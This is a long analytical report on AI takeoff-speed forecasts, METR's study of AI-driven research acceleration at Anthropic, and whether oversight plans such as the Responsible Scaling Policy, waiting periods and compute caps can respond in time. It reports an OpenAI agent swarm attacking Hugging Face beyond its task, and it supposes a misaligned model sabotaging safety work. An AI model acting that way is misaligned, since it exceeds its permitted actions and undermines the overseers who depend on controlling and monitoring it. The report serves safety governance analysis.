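# Which AI safety plans still work if takeoff is much faster or slower than expected

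## What takeoff speed means and how fast it is expected to be

AI takeoff begins when AI can fully automate AI research, so that a company could keep building better models without human researchers. It ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No company had reached the start of takeoff by December 2026. The companies closest to it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published plans for keeping their models safe on the way, as have governments and independent researchers. Some plans rely on testing models for dangerous abilities and halting if a test finds them. Others rely on outside inspectors, on treaties, or on AI models that do the safety research themselves.

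Safety plans take time to carry out. Someone has to run a test, read the result, decide what to do and then do it, while the models keep improving. A plan that works if takeoff lasts a year may be useless if it lasts three weeks. A plan built for a short emergency may also fail if takeoff lasts ten years, because money, secrecy and political agreement have to last as long as the danger does. Forecasters' estimates of how long takeoff will last differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

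### Speed, starting date and the physical economy

Takeoff speed means how short the period is. The date on which it begins, which forecasters call the timeline, is a different question, and a late start is compatible with a very fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of AI development month by month, asks its forecasters for both numbers. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with a takeoff of about one year after it. Eli Lifland's median date was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years. (Both start the clock at automated coding, which is somewhat earlier than automated research.)

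The speed at which AI changes the physical economy is a third quantity, and people often confuse it with the other two. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that the classic definition of takeoff, from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and that both "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms. She proposes a measure based on progress in batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and similar fields. She asks how many years of progress these fields would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work in 2028, where a year of progress is the average yearly progress over the last twenty years.

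On the fast view, automated AI research sets off a feedback loop in software that produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, but afterwards inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop cannot run on software alone. AI and robots must first automate the whole supply chain behind AI, including the chip factories, which takes years and visibly changes the physical world before the fully automated scientist arrives. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated research will speed up progress modestly, or only keep it from stalling.

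If the fast view is right, economic statistics and factory output would give planners no warning, because the decisive change would happen inside a few companies' data centres. Cotra also observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by the word, which makes the takeoff they report longer. Measuring takeoff from the full automation of AI research avoids most of that confusion, but not all of it, because automation will not become complete at a single moment.

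### How the feedback loop works

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models do the work that produces better AI models, which then do that work faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, a quantity that also includes the computing power for experiments. More effort then produces more capable models. Davidson measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks.

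A loop of this kind can speed up or fade. Better software supplies more research labour, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, since researchers pick the easy ideas first. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and a simple model gives the dividing line. The model holds the stock of chips fixed. A is software quality, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips supply twice the research labour. K is all the research effort spent so far, and the model assumes that each doubling of K yields r doublings of A. Once AI does all the research, new effort arrives in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power (1 − 1/r).

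If r is greater than one, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. With r at 2, each doubling of quality takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes just under three and the third takes two. The infinite series of doublings would fit into fourteen months, though in practice the physical limits of the chips would cut it off. With r at exactly one, growth is steady. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so a first doubling of four months is followed by one of eight and one of sixteen. A modest difference in r, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether takeoff lasts about a year or decades.

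Scarce compute is the first brake, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, doubling labour yields only about 46% more progress. In the simple model above, this moves the dividing line for r from 1 to about 1.8. Some economists think extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute grows too. Davidson thinks recent experience at Anthropic has ruled this out, since labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress there without hitting such a limit. He still finds it plausible that progress will hit the limit later.

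Experiments also take time to run. Even if an AI model designs a training run quickly, the run itself may still take two weeks. Davidson also worries that some improvements in algorithms show up only at larger scales of training. If much of past progress was of this sort, better ideas could not substitute for bigger runs, which depend on how fast the world builds data centres.

The remaining limit on takeoff speed is work that is hard to grade. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The choice of a research direction either can't be checked this way or can be checked only years later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new tests of this kind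 of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar gap in safety research. It tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

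A recent study, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), found evidence to the contrary. It tested "experimental taste", the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once someone has fixed the problem. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments so that programming skill would not count. The study ran 20 models on eight open-ended tasks, and the baseline for each task was the best attempt among two or more human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, frontier models have doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025, though their final scores show no break in trend. The tasks also leave out choosing the problem, which models did badly at in METR's tests and in *TASTE*. The brake seems to be loosening for experiments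 with a measurable result, with little sign of this elsewhere.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how much of this was happening inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for the analysis.

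METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public part of METR's evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

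When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only data is the better guide. The choice of data matters because 1.4 is close to the bottom of METR's plausible range.

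METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, but it thinks other factors contributed when the speedup began in late 2025. Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once growth in research compute is counted. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is budgeted separately from the compute for training the final model. If Tadepalli is right, part of what looks like the feedback loop is ordinary spending, and the loop would be weaker than METR's estimate implies if it had to run on a fixed stock of chips.

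Readers cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR reports that it saw no obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot see the analysis behind that finding. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite the gaps. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

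The finding is still far from takeoff, because a company working at twice its old pace still has human researchers in charge. METR reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this.

### From twice the pace to a forecast

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from a doubling of overall progress that the researchers themselves have sped up by a far larger factor. She did not work on the METR study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

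Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If overall progress has doubled and training compute has grown no faster than before, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is no more plentiful than before, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore arrives at about ten times the labour, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

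Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times, which fits. Such reports deserve some caution, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Tadepalli's point also applies here, since the calculation requires a smaller labour figure if research compute grew faster too. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

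The AI Futures Project redid its forecasts within a week of the METR study. The first milestone in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The next is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Every forecaster in the group now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

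The group interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. From that speedup, it used several methods to estimate a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
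| Extending the research speedup gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The full model gives an earlier date than the straight-line extension of research taste, partly because AI usually has better research taste in September 2026 in the model's runs and partly because the model includes the effect of further automation on research speed. Its date moves later when the group also requires a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the growth since then looks less steep. The agreement among the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on overlapping data from one company and an error in that data would shift most of them in the same direction.

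Nearly all of this evidence concerns when takeoff would start, and there is less evidence about how long it would last. In a toy model by Davidson, which the group also consulted, superintelligence arrives in around a year, but this result depends on the assumption that the software loop is strong enough to accelerate without more chips. Davidson calls the METR study a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect acceleration afterwards, which he says is still uncertain. He also says full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop then failed to accelerate.

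### The case for a slower takeoff

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the whole argument that automating tasks leads to an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. He argues that these teams ship somewhat faster but that it is unclear whether users get better software, although people had expected this level of automation to multiply output and make engineers obsolete. He expects the same in AI research. AI can take over the work that people understand well enough to specify as tasks. Humans would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, and their speed would limit how fast the research goes. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress has by most measures slowed, and he thinks AI could make this worse because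 everyone draws ideas from the same few models.

METR partly answers this, because it measured an outcome, how fast models improved, and found that the improvement sped up. But its benchmarks consisted of well-specified tasks, which are the sort of work Narayanan expects AI to take over. The disagreement is about whether AI also improves at the judgement needed between tasks.

The model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much depends on that. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model and divides AI research into steps. Researchers try ideas in small experiments, then run the best one at full scale. Transfer is the share of the gain that remains at full scale. Validity is how strongly a gain on the metric translates into real value, such as a model that is more useful in practice. AI can learn to predict transfer because feedback on it is quick. Validity is hard to measure and easy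 to fake, and checking it may require real-world trials.

In the AI Futures Project's model, all research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity, and TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With a rate of 3 for both, it arrives in June 2027. Nobody has directly measured the validity rate, which accounts for this twenty-month difference. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks and on *TASTE* support the lower rate, though none of these tests measures a rate of improvement. Even the later date is little more than two years away, so this is more an argument against a takeoff in 2027 than an argument for a slow one.

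### How far the expectations have moved

Forecasts like these change quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of *AI 2027* with events and found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the takeoff the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the predicted one. The AI-driven speedup of research was behind schedule in February, but in November Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario.

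The two grades measure different things, since one averages many indicators and the other tracks only the speedup of research. But the speedup drives takeoff, and its grade went from behind to ahead in nine months. In the group's August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 times by November. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The next surprise could as easily be towards slower progress, for instance if compute turns out to limit research once it reaches three times the old pace.

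### Three reference cases and a test

Since no single forecast deserves much trust, it makes more sense to try each plan against several. Three cases cover most of the range:

- In the fast case takeoff lasts a few weeks. The software loop accelerates strongly and no brake holds.
- In the middle case it lasts about one year, close to Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 and to Davidson's toy model.
- In the slow case it lasts ten years or more, because compute, experiments or human judgement hold the pace down, or because the loop has to wait for automated factories.

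Any safety plan can work only if its response time is shorter than the warning window. The warning window is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and the arrival of the capability itself. The response time is how long people following the plan need to detect the danger, decide what to do and do it.

The window between the warning and the danger gets shorter as progress speeds up. Suppose it would last one year at the 2025 pace of progress. At twice that pace it would last six months, at ten times about five weeks, and at fifty times about one week. The table compares these windows with the length of takeoff, assuming that getting from automated research to superintelligence takes ten years of progress at the 2025 pace. Nobody knows the true figure, and ten is a round number that makes the cases easy to compare.

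| Pace compared with 2025 | Warning window | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same | One year | Ten years (slow case) |
| 2 times | Six months | Five years |
| 10 times | Five weeks | One year (middle case) |
| 50 times | One week | Ten weeks |
| 100 times | Under four days | Five weeks (fast case) |

METR's own study took twelve weeks from the first day at Anthropic to publication, and it covered only detection. That fits comfortably into a six-month window. At ten times the 2025 pace, twelve weeks would be more than twice the window, and the models would gain over two years' worth of progress while the evaluators worked. Detection can lag behind events even at today's pace. On 5 November, METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning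 threshold for automated research.

A constant pace is a simplifying assumption, and it mostly makes the time available to respond look longer than it would be. If the loop accelerates, that time shrinks as takeoff proceeds. A company that had six months after its first alarm might have six weeks after its third, so an early success is weak evidence that the next attempt will work. People outside the companies, including governments, have even less time if they wait for public evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a constant pace apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

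If takeoff is slow, most plans pass the test easily but are hard to sustain. A measure that makes a company lose its lead, or a country its growth, has to survive a decade of changes in management and government while the alarm that justified it fades. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below half. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

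## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is voluntary and works through if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous capability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has it, certain safeguards must be in place. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the policy's third version, gives the example of biological knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

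Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can support the same if-then commitment, because it requires nothing until the capability appears. The policy therefore doesn't depend on when that happens, but it does depend on takeoff speed, because the company still needs time to build the safeguards once a model has passed the threshold. Requiring them earlier would help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants agreed on two thresholds for AI that does AI research by itself, and on four recommendations for developers to follow before their models reach those thresholds.

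### What became of the promise to pause

For almost two and a half years, the policy committed Anthropic to stop and wait if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Anthropic loosened its testing rules before it changed this promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the thresholds, saying the science of testing was too immature to justify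 a precise number. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level.

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

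Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that pass its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
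- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy is therefore weakest in the situation that puts the most pressure on Anthropic to cut corners. A fast takeoff would make this problem worse, because Anthropic would have only days to find out what its competitors had built and how well they had secured it.

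### The threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic singles out AI research because rapid progress there could bring on every other danger in the policy at once. It added a threshold for it in October 2024 and has rewritten the definition several times. Under version 3.4, models can pass the threshold in either of two ways. They pass if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which is roughly where takeoff begins. They also pass, probably much earlier, if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

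- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to lead to still more acceleration.

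Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of compound growth into one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers' productivity has to rise more than threefold to achieve this, for the reasons Cotra gives.

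A threshold for researchers' output would have been triggered earlier. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In all of his economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025, and some of his colleagues reject his conclusion. Anthropic chose to track the pace of progress instead. This is closer to the danger, since extra output may achieve little if compute is the bottleneck, but the evidence arrives later.

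The July revision settled that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI has restored it to that rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the slowdown could go on cancelling the gains from AI. The decision fits the threshold's purpose of catching the start of runaway improvement. However, it also means that AI could take over a large share of the research without meeting the threshold. If the other causes of the slowdown then went away, the pace would jump with little warning. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

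Once models pass the threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- run ambitious research projects on defending its models against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings
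- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme
- publish risk reports on all this, with at least one outside reviewer

The plan doesn't include a pause. The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. A developer should show that its security would probably stop well-resourced attackers, which is about the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND. It should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

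Anthropic decides whether its own models have passed the threshold, and the policy sets no benchmark for measuring the pace. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and decide what it means for development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Outside review is compulsory if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk themselves. The Trust can also demand an outside review at any time.

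### How the threshold worked in 2026

The first report under the new policy relied on thin evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that came after the model's release, including METR's own tests. The review came more than two months after the report, but the delay did no harm at the pace of AI progress in early 2026.

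Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a more serious test. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

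The estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz traces them through Anthropic's publications, from at least 1.5 times the old pace in a late September document on Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in a later document on a Haiku model and about 1.9 times in early November, when the data included more unreleased models. On 5 November, METR reported from its review of the August report that the July models had plausibly already passed the threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that they carried a low risk of catastrophe. The same week, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

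On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

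The two statements still leave it unclear what the policy now requires. The compulsory outside review and the commitments to delay apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic has not identified any released model as highly capable. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers models it will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait before using new models for research, but the policy does not require either.

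METR's review does not show that Anthropic was careless in August. METR had evidence up to the end of October, and it said only that an earlier crossing was plausible. Its estimate of a doubled pace was also highly uncertain, so a careful company could have read the July data either way. In November, Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for a model that clearly qualified. Anthropic also deserves some credit for openness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was at first sceptical of these reports, but that Anthropic has disclosed a great deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

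### What the policy assumes about speed

The policy can only work if Anthropic recognises a doubling of the pace soon after it happens. If the July models had passed the threshold, the company took 118 days to say so. Some of that delay is hard to avoid, because a trend in capabilities shows only after several models, and one unusually good model can look like a trend. Anthropic could declare the threshold passed as soon as a doubling falls within the range of uncertainty, but this would cause more false alarms. Waiting for near certainty would take much longer, since METR's range for the speedup starts at only 1.3 times. Better tests would narrow the range, but Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

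The policy also treats each risk report as valid until the next one, three to six months later. The table converts the policy's delays into years of progress at the 2025 pace, again assuming that the whole takeoff amounts to ten such years.

| Delay | At 2 times the 2025 pace | At 10 times (middle case) | At 100 times (fast case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of a report's coverage to publication (up to 30 days) | Two months | Ten months | Eight years |
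| From one report to the next (three to six months) | Six months to a year | Two and a half to five years | Longer than takeoff |
| From 15 July to Anthropic's announcement on 10 November 2026 (118 days) | Eight months | Three years | Longer than takeoff |

Anthropic's rule on extra reports is a partial remedy. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This works if progress is twice as fast as in 2025, and perhaps if it is five times as fast, but in the fast case most of takeoff would be over before the analysis was due. Anthropic lists the chance that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August analysis of misalignment.

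An older version of the policy was better suited to acceleration in one respect. From October 2024, Anthropic tied its full assessments partly to progress, with a new one due after a fourfold increase in effective compute. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, that increase takes between seven and eight months. At ten times that pace it would take 23 days, so assessments would automatically become more frequent. This would help only if the testers could keep up, and METR's study took far longer than 23 days. Version 3.4 returned to fixed intervals for its regular reports.

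The last assumption is that Anthropic can build the safeguards within the warning window. A company can set up AI searches of its logs in advance and then expand them. But Anthropic describes its work on security against the best-resourced attackers as exploratory research, which may not produce a defence in time, or at all. Anthropic also states that the policy's goals for improving safeguards are public targets, not hard commitments. Even existing safeguards can have large gaps. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not cover 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026. That eleven-month gap is about as long as the entire takeoff in the middle case.

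In the fast case, the policy fails once takeoff has begun, because its reports would describe models that Anthropic had already replaced and there would be no time to add safeguards. The threshold can still be useful because it comes before takeoff. Humans were still in charge of Anthropic's research when the company announced that it had passed the threshold, and most of the forecasts above put full automation in 2027. The months in between are the warning window for a fast takeoff, but the policy does not require Anthropic to slow down during them.

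In the slow case, Anthropic would have time to measure the pace, correct mistakes and build the safeguards. But it would also have time to weaken the policy, and the revisions so far give some evidence of how likely that is. The promise to pause stayed in the policy for 29 months, and a slow takeoff lasts at least four times as long. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping the promise, while most of the smaller changes came from problems with testing and measurement. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose every redaction in a public report.

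Anthropic narrowed the definition of its research threshold in July and declared the threshold passed four months later, though the change had looked like a way to avoid doing so. It weakened the policy more by changing what happens when a threshold is passed. Anthropic had promised to stop if it passed one without adequate safeguards, but now it has to produce a list of plans and a report. The board can approve further changes after consulting the Trust, and no outsider can block them. If takeoff is slow, the policy still works for measuring and disclosing risk, but it probably won't restrain Anthropic unless its competitors have to accept the same limits.

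## Waiting periods and compute caps

Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, but in 2026 people inside the industry began asking for limits on every company at once. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means delaying when companies build AI of a given capability, without pausing development. In November, Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would involve, and that policymakers would adopt a flawed method if nobody worked out a good one first.

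The two most concrete methods so far are waiting periods and compute caps. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve later models until a fixed time after training. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make models more capable.

### From an open letter to a proposed law

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published about a week after the letter, lists several options. In the simplest, the government orders a temporary halt to capability improvements. In another, companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. A third lets companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months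 earlier. The group would ideally prefer a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, but thinks outside assessors would need more time to prepare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating with other democratic countries on safety standards and speed, and finally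 coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

His second essay, published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for a US law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and names five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
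- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government paces the frontier, either by limiting compute for AI research or by blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

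CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to both forms of the last principle but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) calls a rule such as a fixed cap unconditional, because it applies whatever the evidence shows. A conditional rule applies only if a test or risk assessment comes out badly.

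An unconditional rule already in force has no response time, because nobody has to detect or decide anything. A conditional rule can be as slow as Anthropic's own threshold, unless the law makes the company wait until it has shown that its model is safe. Slow assessment would then delay the company instead of letting the danger get ahead of the assessors. But it would also put heavy pressure on the assessors to approve models on weak evidence. Commenting on Amodei's plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, given the state of the science. He still supports the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

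### What Anthropic is trying out

Anthropic has started a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites competition and investors as the reasons the wait is 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

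People working on safety and security can use the new model immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The exemption gives safety researchers better tools than capability researchers for two weeks. It also means a badly misaligned model could do harm from its first day, in the part of the company where sabotage would be hardest to repair.

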